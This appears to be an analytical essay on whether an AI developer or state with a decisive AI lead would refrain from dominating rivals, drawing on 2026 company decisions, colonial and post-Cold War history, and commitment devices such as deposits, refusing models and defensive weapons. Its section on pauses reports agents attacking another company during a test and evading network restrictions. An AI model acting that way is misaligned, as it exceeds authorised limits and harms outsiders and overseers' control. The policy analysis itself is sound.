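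How much lead a firm would gain by keeping its model to itself depends on what rivals can use instead. Suppose the freed computers speed up the firm's research by 0.2 months of progress per month, and losing access to the model slows its main rival by 0.3. Over four months, the lead grows by two months at a total cost of about $22 billion, or $11 billion for each month gained. If another company sells a model almost as good, the rival may be slowed by only 0.05, and the lead grows by just one month for the same $22 billion.

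This looks like a poor decision in ordinary business terms. To recover the $22 billion within a year of returning to the market, the firm would need a third more revenue than it would otherwise have had, plus enough to cover the cost of earning that extra revenue.

A firm that hoped to dominate would reason differently. Suppose a decisive lead would bring in $3 trillion, a tenth of the market Anthropic has talked about. Withholding its technology for four months would then be worthwhile if doing so raised the firm's chance of winning that lead by about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody can measure so small a change, so directors who already believed in the prize could easily persuade themselves that it justified giving up the revenue. Lost revenue is therefore a strong reason to keep selling when the lead is ordinary, but it weakens when the lead seems decisive.

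### What companies withheld in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, saying that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made it too dangerous. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Constantin reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months, presumably counting from before the announcement. Amodei thought the company had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting.

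OpenAI took a narrower approach in September, when it put GPT-6 Astra on sale but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers because it had classed the model as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models altogether (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

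A company that wanted to hoard its best models could publicly give the same safety reasons for withholding them, so how it uses those models internally is better evidence of its motives.

| What the company held back | Stated reason | Likely effect on its own lead |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Danger of cyberattacks | Fewer sales, but research could continue |
| Full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | Danger of cyberattacks | Small, because a restricted version was on sale |
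| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Detection of misuse needs improvement | Fewer sales, but research could continue |
| Start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for the next Claude | Protection of the weights and better alignment | Slower progress |
| Use of a new Anthropic model to improve its successors for 14 days | Time for people to study the model | Slightly slower progress |

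A company trying to build a secret lead might well have taken the first three steps, but the last two would make little sense for it because they slow its own research. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and may postpone it again. It has also reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, according to Mynavi News.

Other explanations remain possible. Sceptics quoted by Freedom Bunker suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Protecting a model's weights from theft keeps criminals from misusing it, but also keeps rivals from catching up. In the same article, unnamed people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI claim that both firms have unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. Anonymous claims are weak evidence, but these match what one would expect to see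 early in Kokotajlo's scenario.

The leading companies have kept releasing new models, however. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, responding to calls for a slowdown, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by outsiders but widen the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else can use.

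### Charters, owners and staff

Some AI companies have written limits on their own ambition into their founding documents. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. These promises are relevant to a firm with a decisive lead, but the charter gives foreign governments and rival firms no way to enforce them.

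Ownership structures are slightly stronger. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's business. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

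OpenAI's board tested such a structure in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that directors with the formal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to use it if staff and investors want the executive to stay, although the dispute was not about domination and the board explained itself badly.

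Employees can also push towards restraint. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let it expire. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. In July 2026 staff at AI companies published an open letter on "pacing the frontier", and Amodei used the phrase for an essay in September. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI. Alberto thinks, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that the resignation and warning had already brought safety worries into the mainstream.

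Staff have influence because companies compete for them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. Staff influence shrinks as AI does more of the research, because a company whose models can build their successors loses less when someone resigns.

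### Pauses and proposals to slow down

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. In July a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the final stage of training for models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. It paused other work with its most capable models in September, after an agent got around network restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

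OpenAI probably lost money and time through these pauses, but self-interest is enough to explain them, because customers do not want a system that attacks strangers and a company cannot safely use one either. The pauses are evidence that a firm will slow down when it does not trust its own models, but a firm with obedient models would not have that reason to slow down.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Altman promised to match. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and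 the United States' lead.

The plan would therefore preserve the leader's position. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes the co-founder's condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's monopoly. Trump also rejected it, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

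Two months later Amodei still thought a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable, but he announced steps that Anthropic had taken alone. He presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants Congress to require of everyone. If a model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, 14 days is about an eighth of its useful life in research, while 60 to 90 days is between a half and three-quarters. That difference is a fair measure of how much more a company will give up when its competitors must do the same.

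Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it does not. He also complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

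### Anthropic's revised pledge to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 the company replaced this rule with promises that depend on what its competitors do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

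Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay if it has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024. The delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

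The change upset some people who had relied on the old rule. Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change conceded in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post published the same day, that the company was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". One reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

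Unlike most forces that might hold a leader back, the new pledge becomes stronger as the lead grows. It places no obligation on Anthropic in a close race, and the greatest obligation when the company is far ahead and a delay would hurt it least. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may be near the required level of capability, but the condition about competitors is hard to meet because American laboratories are only a few months apart.

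The pledge also limits how long a pause can last, because pausing uses up the lead on which the pledge depends. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and considered three months the minimum significant lead, a complete halt could last only five months before the pledge lapsed. Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and its board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic published eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026.

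Most importantly for other countries, the pledge is about catastrophic risk rather than domination. It comes close to the subject of domination in one part, where Anthropic recommends that the most capable models have controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting round the rules on how the company's own staff may use them. Those controls could prevent a private seizure of power, but they would not stop the company from lawfully helping its government to coerce a rival.

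### A firm alone, and its government

Unlike the chartered trading companies, no AI company has an army. A firm with a decisive technical lead could take over markets, buy up computing capacity, influence opinion and break into networks. But its government could still cut off its electricity, refuse it export licences or arrest its directors.

Kokotajlo hoped that a project with a well-controlled AI would decline to take over the world and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. Enforcing the ban would still mean pressing a lead to coerce unwilling countries, and the American government seems unlikely to leave the decision to a company.

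A government is most likely to step in once it believes that a model matters for war, especially if the firm refuses to cooperate, as the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic's limits on military use suggests. But the government may learn of the model late. Anthropic's February policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, which must cover any unreleased model that does large-scale autonomous research. If progress has doubled in speed, as much now happens in six months as used to happen in a year. Evaluators inside the company could shorten the delay if they can see enough and are free to tell officials what they find.

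Amodei wants the law to let regulators block dangerous training and internal use, which would give the government control without ownership. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would have this power. His objection is stronger against a full government takeover. A government would not need customers to pay for the computers, since $22 billion is between 2% and 3% of annual US defence spending. It might still let the company sell older models abroad, to keep allies dependent on American systems, while reserving the best one for itself.

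## How powers behaved when no rival could hit back

Fear of retaliation makes much of the historical evidence on restraint hard to interpret. During the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, so nobody knows how long principle alone would have restrained the United States. Two other cases mostly avoid this difficulty. In the nineteenth century, European states confronted African and Asian peoples who had no means of attacking Europe. After 1991, the United States confronted many countries that could do it little harm. If these powers held back, it must have been for other reasons, such as cost, law, conscience or opposition at home.

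### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Hoffman (2015) estimates that Europeans ruled or had once ruled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. Both figures include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. When he tried to check the 1800 figure, he got between 36% and 51%, so the rise may have been smaller, but it was still very large.

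In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to his history *Power over Peoples*, Headrick (2010) explains that European expansion had nearly stalled before new technology revived it. Afghans had defeated a British army, France was suffering heavy losses in Algeria, and expeditions into the African interior kept failing. Steamboats, medicine and better guns then removed many of the obstacles.

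Steam let warships travel up rivers. In the First Opium War (1839–42), British steamers fought their way up the Yangtze, towing sailing ships that bombarded the shore. They also blocked the canal that carried Beijing's food. China had to pay an indemnity, give up Hong Kong and accept trade on British terms. Quinine, which protects against malaria, and other medical advances let Europeans survive in tropical Africa. By Hoffman's figures, 97% of British troops in West Africa between 1823 and 1836 died or had to leave the army, but by 1909–13 the death rate was below 1%.

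In 1893 the British South Africa Company, a chartered firm that Cecil Rhodes controlled, attacked the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe. The company had promised its volunteers farms, gold claims and a share of captured cattle. About 700 Europeans with the new machine guns defeated 5,000 Ndebele warriors, and the company doubled its territory. The Ndebele suffered more than 30 casualties for every European killed or wounded.

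The Ndebele warriors had rifles and were not many steps behind their opponents, but they still lost badly. Their defeat is some evidence that a leader could dominate rivals who are only one step behind, which *Against racing to AGI* doubts. However, their tactics were partly to blame, since they charged machine guns across open ground.

In such campaigns, *p* in the payoff condition was close to 1 and *C* was small. Colonising French West Africa took only 0.29% of France's annual budget, so even a modest prize could justify it. Conquest could also attract the people with the most influence over policy even when it was a bad investment for their country. According to research that Hoffman cites, the British Empire made no profit between 1880 and 1912 but shifted income from middle-class taxpayers to the upper classes.

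Headrick thinks a technical advantage is itself a motive for imperialism, because being able to coerce others makes it tempting to do so. This supports Patell and Guest's worry that a state's aims may grow as dominance becomes achievable.

### Peace in Europe and conquest abroad

In the same decades, European governments fought each other much less. By Hoffman's count, which leaves out colonial and naval campaigns, the combined length of wars within western Europe fell from 115 years per century between 1650 and 1815 (several wars often ran at once) to 26 between 1816 and 1913. Military deaths fell from about 41,000 a year to 9,000. He argues that rulers now risked their thrones if they lost, cared less about glory and found it easier to settle disputes by dividing what they wanted.

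The governments that became more cautious towards their equals also conquered most of Africa, so a general dislike of war cannot explain their caution. One obvious difference is that France, unlike the Ndebele, could hurt Britain.

Some people objected on moral grounds. In 1840 William Gladstone condemned the First Opium War in the House of Commons, and a motion against the government's handling of China failed by only nine votes. In 1857 the Commons censured the government over a second war with China. This domestic check worked as the constitution intended, but the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, called an election, won it and continued the war.

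### Where conquest stopped

Hoffman's *The Power of Gunpowder* (Caltech Magazine, 2016) lists China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire as the only real exceptions to European colonisation by 1914. A fuller list would include Ethiopia, Siam (now Thailand) and Afghanistan. Practical obstacles explain most of these exceptions.

Afghanistan was too hard for the British to hold because they struggled to supply their troops there and their tactics did not suit mountain warfare against guerrillas. China could still resist strongly enough to make outright conquest impractical, so Europeans forced it to grant trade concessions instead. The United States did the same to Japan, which then adopted Western weapons and industry quickly enough to become a great power itself. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europeans and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

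Rivalry between empires protected some weaker states. Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854 partly to keep it from dominating the Ottoman Empire, and in 1896 they agreed to leave the core of Siam independent as a buffer between their colonies. But rivalry also sped up conquest elsewhere. Hoffman describes a widespread belief among European leaders that their nations needed colonies to compete. A government that expected a rival to take a territory saw little value in leaving that territory alone, which means a low *V* in the payoff condition.

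After the First World War, little territory remained that Europeans could profitably take. Western critics and colonial nationalists were also gaining influence, but the empires survived until the Second World War ruined western Europe's military power. Headrick adds that technology no longer guaranteed victory. France, the Soviet Union and the United States all controlled the air but lost to insurgents on the ground.

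### The East India Company

The most successful corporate conqueror was the English East India Company. After its troops won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it replaced the ruler of Bengal with an ally. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Headrick credits its victories in India to better tactics and organisation rather than better weapons.

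The British government first asked for a share of the proceeds, and a law soon required the company to pay it £400,000 a year. Ministers took more control when the company ran short of money. *British India*, on the site A Web of English History, reports that a famine in Bengal between 1770 and 1772 killed a sixth of the population and cut the company's territorial revenue by £400,000, while its military costs rose by more than £160,000. The company was close to bankruptcy and appealed to Parliament for help.

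Parliament responded in 1773 with a law that gave the government a say in choosing the company's governor-general and council. According to its preamble, the company's charters had not been enough to prevent "various abuses" (the law is reproduced in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management*). The *1784 India Act* separated trading from ruling and created a six-man Board of Control whose members changed with the government.

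The 1784 law also declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of this nation", as quoted in *Pitt's India Act*. Over the next 65 years, the company defeated Mysore, the Marathas and the Sikhs. *Pitt's India Act* attributes the change of policy to the rise of Napoleon and French interest in India, so on this account fear of a rival overrode a moral commitment that Parliament had written into law.

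In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year the British government took over its territories. The government had needed a century to bring the company fully under control, partly because letters to India took months. A modern government could act against an AI firm much faster. But Britain kept the company's conquests, so this precedent gives little reason to hope that public control of a dominant firm will protect foreigners.

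### Ikenberry on leaders that bind themselves

The United States after the Cold War looks like a more encouraging case. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks what a state does with the power it suddenly gains by winning a major war. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or build institutions that restrict both itself and them.

Ikenberry describes the third option, which he calls strategic restraint, as a trade. The leader accepts limits on how it uses its power now, and in return weaker states accept rules that suit the leader and may still suit it after its advantage has shrunk. The resulting institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution keeps the winner of one election from taking everything, so weaker states can accept a loss without fearing that it will be permanent. Ikenberry expects strategic restraint to be most common when the leader is far ahead, because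 it can then offer more and the others have more to fear, and among democracies, because their commitments are harder to undo.

Ikenberry's main example is the period from 1944 to 1951, when the United States led the creation of the United Nations, NATO, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. After the Cold War, the United States led its nearest rival by a larger margin than any leading state had in three centuries, yet its allies in Europe and Japan did not unite against it. He also argues that Western institutions reassured Soviet leaders, who accepted a united Germany in NATO with little resistance.

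The allies' behaviour may have other explanations. They depended on American protection, and the political scientist William Wohlforth thinks opposing the United States would have been far too expensive. Ikenberry himself notes that the United States tried to bind other countries while leaving itself as free as possible. Toft points out in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* that Ikenberry's later work pays more attention to weaknesses within this order.

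The trade is also less attractive to a leader that expects its decisive lead to last, because it has no need to lock in favourable rules. A state that expects to decline has good reason to do so while it can, so strategic restraint is more likely when a lead is large but temporary.

### Monteiro on a sole great power at war

Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) points to countries outside this circle of allies. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Monteiro compares the share of years that great powers spent at war in three periods.

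| Period | Great powers | Share of their years spent at war | Chance that a great power enters a war in a given year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 4.2% |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3.4% |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 18.2% |

Monteiro argues that a small state threatened by one superpower could turn to the other until the Soviet collapse left it without that option. Some small states then armed themselves because they could not be sure what the United States intended. Washington opposed this, which led to war.

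The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It spreads the 14 years that great powers spent at war during the Cold War over two countries. The United States alone was at war for at most 32% of that period, if it fought in all 14 years, and for 59% of the later one. Eleven of the 13 later years at war also followed the attacks of September 2001, which led the United States to invade Afghanistan.

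Ikenberry and Monteiro write mostly about different countries, so both could be right. Institutions may have reassured Germany and Japan, but the United States still invaded Iraq in 2003 without Security Council approval.

### What the United States did with its margin

| Country | Nuclear weapons? | What the United States did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Thousands | Expanded NATO; left the treaty limiting missile defence | Attack its territory or arsenal |
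| China | A small arsenal | Sent two aircraft carriers during the 1996 Taiwan crisis; expanded trade | Attack it or try to stop its economic growth in the 1990s |
| North Korea | Possibly in the 1990s; first test in 2006 | Considered bombing its reactor in 1994; imposed sanctions | Invade |
| Iraq | None | Drove it from Kuwait in 1991; overthrew its government in 2003 | Annex territory |
| Yugoslavia | None | Bombed it in 1999 until it withdrew from Kosovo | Invade Serbia |
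| Afghanistan | None | Overthrew its government in 2001 | Annex territory |
| Libya | None; gave up its programme in 2003 | Joined an air campaign in 2011 that helped rebels win | Occupy it |

The pattern fits Monteiro's distinction between "major powers", which can deter the United States, and "minor powers", which cannot. All eight other nuclear states count as major powers, and the United States attacked none of them. The more recent attacks on Venezuela and Iran also fit, since neither had nuclear weapons.

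The count alone is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevented attacks, however. In Monteiro's data, the United States fought three of roughly 184 countries without nuclear weapons. If every country had faced the same risk, with or without nuclear weapons, there would still be about an 88% chance that all eight nuclear states avoided war with the United States. Better evidence is that the United States did not fight Russia, China or North Korea after they acquired nuclear weapons, although they were among its main adversaries. But North Korea could deter an attack partly with artillery aimed at Seoul, and Mexico and Canada were in no danger of invasion despite having no deterrent.

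The closest case to an AI leader's choice is how the United States treated Russia. Monteiro cites a 2006 argument by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that the United States had a chance of destroying Russia's whole nuclear arsenal in a first strike. The United States did not try, and it kept reducing its own arsenal. But a few surviving missiles could have destroyed American cities, so deterrence explains American restraint as well as principle does.

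### Why the two cases differ

European empires annexed land when they could, while the United States overthrew governments without annexing territory. Several things had changed between the two eras, but fear of retaliation cannot explain the difference. Iraq in 2003 was little more able to strike the American homeland than the Ndebele had been to strike London.

By 1991 conquest was illegal, and land was worth less to a rich industrial economy. Either could explain why a dominant power would not take territory, and the Gulf War helps separate them a little. American forces helped retake Kuwait, which had nearly a tenth of the world's known oil, and its government returned. The low value of land cannot explain why the United States did not keep Kuwait. But it also had practical reasons not to, since keeping the oil would have wrecked the coalition and alarmed every other supplier.

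The victims' moral standing had also changed by 2003. Headrick cites the historian Michael Adas, who argues that Europeans took their technical superiority as proof that they were religiously, culturally and even biologically superior. Many therefore gave little weight to the interests of the people they conquered. American leaders in 2003 at least claimed to be acting for Iraqis. If a future leading state or firm took its AI advantage as proof of its own merit, moral objections could weaken as its power grew.

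European powers raced one another for colonies, while the United States had no comparable rival after 1991. If China and the United States competed for control over third countries, they might behave more like the colonial powers than like America in the 1990s.

The colonial record therefore favours explanations based on difficulty, risk and opportunity. Europeans generally stopped where conquest was difficult or would provoke another great power, and rarely because of moral objections. The American record is better evidence that norms and small expected gains can prevent annexation, but poor evidence that they prevent war or the overthrow of governments.

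Neither power had machines that could replace soldiers and officials. Colonial governments relied on local rulers and troops, and the occupation of Iraq cost the United States far more than the invasion. AI might make control much cheaper. Neither power knew that it could safely disarm a nuclear rival either. If AI made that possible, Russia and China would lose the protection that separates them from the states Monteiro calls minor powers, which the United States has repeatedly been willing to fight.

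## Whether a leader can bind itself before it leads

A nuclear power that expects an AI leader to disarm it has a reason to attack while it still can. It acts on what it expects, whatever the leader really intends, so restraint keeps the peace only if rivals believe in it beforehand. Patell and Guest think an adversary might even accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid being crushed.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe, either because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest or because the promiser can no longer break it. Ordinary assurances often meet neither condition. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but in 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. A Chinese government that remembered this would want more than a signed promise from the United States.

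In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for a stronger assurance that the United States could offer. They argue that reassuring adversaries would benefit the United States too, and so is not an undue concession, because a war with a near-equal would badly harm the country even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

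### Why a promise made today may not hold

Patell and Guest see two problems with promises about a decisive lead. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty large enough to hurt the United States today might be trivial once AI had made it far richer and left other countries unable to punish it. Its present behaviour is also weak evidence of how it would act then, because other states still constrain it today.

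The other is the type shift problem discussed earlier, that a leader's aims may change. Suppose a rival believes that the current president is sincere. It still has to ask how likely it is that whoever holds the lead later will want to use it. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking only if

$$a \le \frac{w}{h}$$

where *a* is the chance that the leader turns aggressive, *w* is what a war now would cost the rival, and *h* is the harm it would suffer if the leader crushed it later. If *w* is 50 and *h* is 500, the rival attacks when it puts the chance above 10%. Few governments could be 90% sure of another country's intentions several years ahead.

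### Costs that a pretender would also pay

Statements of intent are easy to make, so states often try to prove their intentions by making sacrifices, known as costly signals. Patell and Guest apply political scientist Kai Quek's classification of these signals.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Does its conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
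| Sunk cost | Now | No | The cost of building a military base abroad |
| Installment cost | Later | No | The cost of running that base every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | A deposit that a third party holds |

Sunk and installment costs can show that a state is serious about fighting, but not that it will hold back. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 30. An honest leader, with nothing to gain from domination, would pay up to 30 to reassure its rival and avoid that war. A pretender that expected to gain 500 from domination would pay up to 530, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate later. The pretender will therefore match any payment the honest leader is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from it.

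Penalties that a leader faces only if it breaks its promise usually do not reveal who is honest either, but if they are large enough they give a dishonest leader a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive leader gives itself away by refusing to make the promise at all. This might happen if the leader feared leaving its lead unused more than it feared an immediate war.

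### How large a deposit would have to be

Suppose a leader has promised not to dominate other countries and would lose 20 points in reputation by breaking its word. If domination would leave it only 10 points better off than peace, even an aggressive leader keeps the promise, so a public pledge is enough to bind it.

Now suppose AI raises the gain from domination to 500. Breaking the promise leaves the leader 480 better off, so a rival has no reason to believe it. The promise becomes credible again only if

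$$R + F \ge D$$

where *R* is the loss of reputation, *F* the deposit the leader would forfeit and *D* the gain from domination. The deposit must be at least 480. It must be 500 if nobody is left whose opinion matters to the leader. Patell and Guest think some of the reputational cost would survive, since a country might prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

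An aggressive leader might also take its deposit back by force. If it had an even chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to double to 960. As a partial remedy, Patell and Guest suggest letting the holder destroy the deposit as soon as it detects an attack, so the leader would have to strike its victim and the holder at the same time.

The timing of repayment is also a problem. If the leader recovered its deposit on a fixed date, it could wait for that date and attack the next day. Delaying repayment until long after the leader had reached an agreed level of AI would at least give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Whatever the date, a deposit big enough to deter a would-be hegemon is probably too big for any legislature to approve.

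### How a rival's doubts help

These demanding figures apply when the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive lead. Patell and Guest think full credibility is hardest to achieve in that case and much easier when the rival realistically doubts that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one.

Suppose the rival puts these chances at 50%, 60% and 40%. Their product is a 12% chance of being crushed, which is above the example's 10% threshold, so the rival attacks. If American reassurance lowers the last figure from 40% to 30%, the product falls to 9% and the rival waits. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the same reassurance would lower its estimate only from 40% to 30%, still far above the threshold, and it would attack anyway.

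Modest measures can be useful even if none would stop a determined leader. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, closing the gaps in war powers law, and giving Congress fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI. They think several such measures together might reassure an adversary even if one alone would not. But a new rule for AI-designed weapons could lead foreign governments to think such weapons are on the way.

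The rival also needs the promise to last only until it catches up, so the commitment problem is easier to solve for a temporary lead than for a decisive one. Reassurance therefore works best when rivals have the least to fear, a weakness the payoff condition shares.

### AI systems that refuse

Developers write model specifications, documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States could have developers include respect for other countries' sovereignty in these documents. A system that reliably followed such a rule would refuse to help crush a rival, whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest call this kind of device a foreclosure guarantee, because it removes an option instead of penalizing it.

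They raise several objections themselves. Users often get models to do things developers have tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would need proof that every powerful American system it knew about had the restriction and kept it. It would also need proof that no secret system existed, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

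A model that always refused to plan an attack could still make scientific discoveries that people turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the restriction. Developers might try to make each generation pass the rule on to the next, but a system designed to resist changes to its aims is dangerous if those aims are wrong. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

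Another possibility is to build chips that cannot run systems with certain abilities. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the necessary technology may take several years to develop. Such chips would not solve the problem of discoveries with both peaceful and military uses.

A written rule still has some value if removing it requires a public procedure and leaves a record. These requirements would slow an aggressive government down and might alert opponents at home. But a record published afterwards would do little to reassure a rival that feared a surprise attack.

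### Chips held abroad

Computing capacity avoids one problem with deposits because its owner can use it remotely. The United States could house a large number of AI chips in a country it has little control over and keep running its models on them. It would never need the chips back, so there would be no repayment date to wait for. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

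A deposit of chips abroad is easier to check than a model's training, since a rival can see a data centre and inspectors can count the chips inside. But the deposit matters less to the leader as it builds more chips at home. If the chips abroad are worth 480 to the leader when it makes its promise, but only 48 after its own capacity grows, they no longer deter it from breaking the promise. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects. However, a president seems unlikely to give up world domination to keep such objects safe.

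The host would also gain power over the United States. It might threaten to seize the chips during an unrelated dispute, or let someone steal the models running on them. Congress would be reluctant to entrust the chips to a country strong enough to resist American pressure.

### Weapons that can only defend

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use in attack. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an enemy attack, or disable itself on entering another country's airspace. States already put electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, although those locks stop individuals rather than governments.

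Patell and Guest set three demanding conditions. Adversaries must be able to confirm that the limits are real and that nobody has removed them. The shields must make up a large enough share of the arsenal, since a state with enough ordinary weapons could attack with those instead. The system must also be one that neither side can fool. The owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons, while the enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Each side would also push for rules that it secretly knew how to cheat.

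A location limit is simpler because the weapon only has to determine its location, not who started a war. But the limit would not stop an attack through computer networks, which is one of the most likely ways to use an AI lead.

Patell and Guest's last device would punish the leader automatically. For example, a system that detected an American first strike could cut the power to important military data centres. They compare it to the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. A power switch would not depend on other governments' cooperation, but a false alarm, or one forged by an enemy, could disable the country's defences.

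Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these stronger devices today, and they do not claim that it should. If a leader ever binds itself this way, it will probably do so while it still doubts it will win the race. Similarly, American self-binding after 1945 made most sense for a country that expected its advantage to shrink.

### Rideout and mutual restraint

Two proposals from RAND researchers are less demanding. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their Rideout strategy is to build a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can survive the transition however it goes and keep its options open. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

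In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr also centres his plan on resilience but adds promises. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also show restraint with new AI capabilities, to avoid giving the impression that it meant to subjugate anyone. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and he also wants better intelligence and continued American investment in AI.

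Resilience changes the rival's calculation even if the rival believes none of the leader's promises. The 10% threshold applies if a preventive attack would certainly stop the leader's project. With only an even chance of stopping it, the rival would attack only if it put the danger above 20%. A well-protected leader can therefore keep the peace with weaker reassurances.

The same protection makes the leader safer from retaliation, which lowers *L* in the payoff condition. Rideout limits what others can do to the United States and leaves the United States free to use a lead as it likes. Weaker countries would be safer only if they hardened their own systems too. Mazarr's plan offers them more, because both governments would make promises and he wants each to be confident that it could withstand a sudden bid for dominance.

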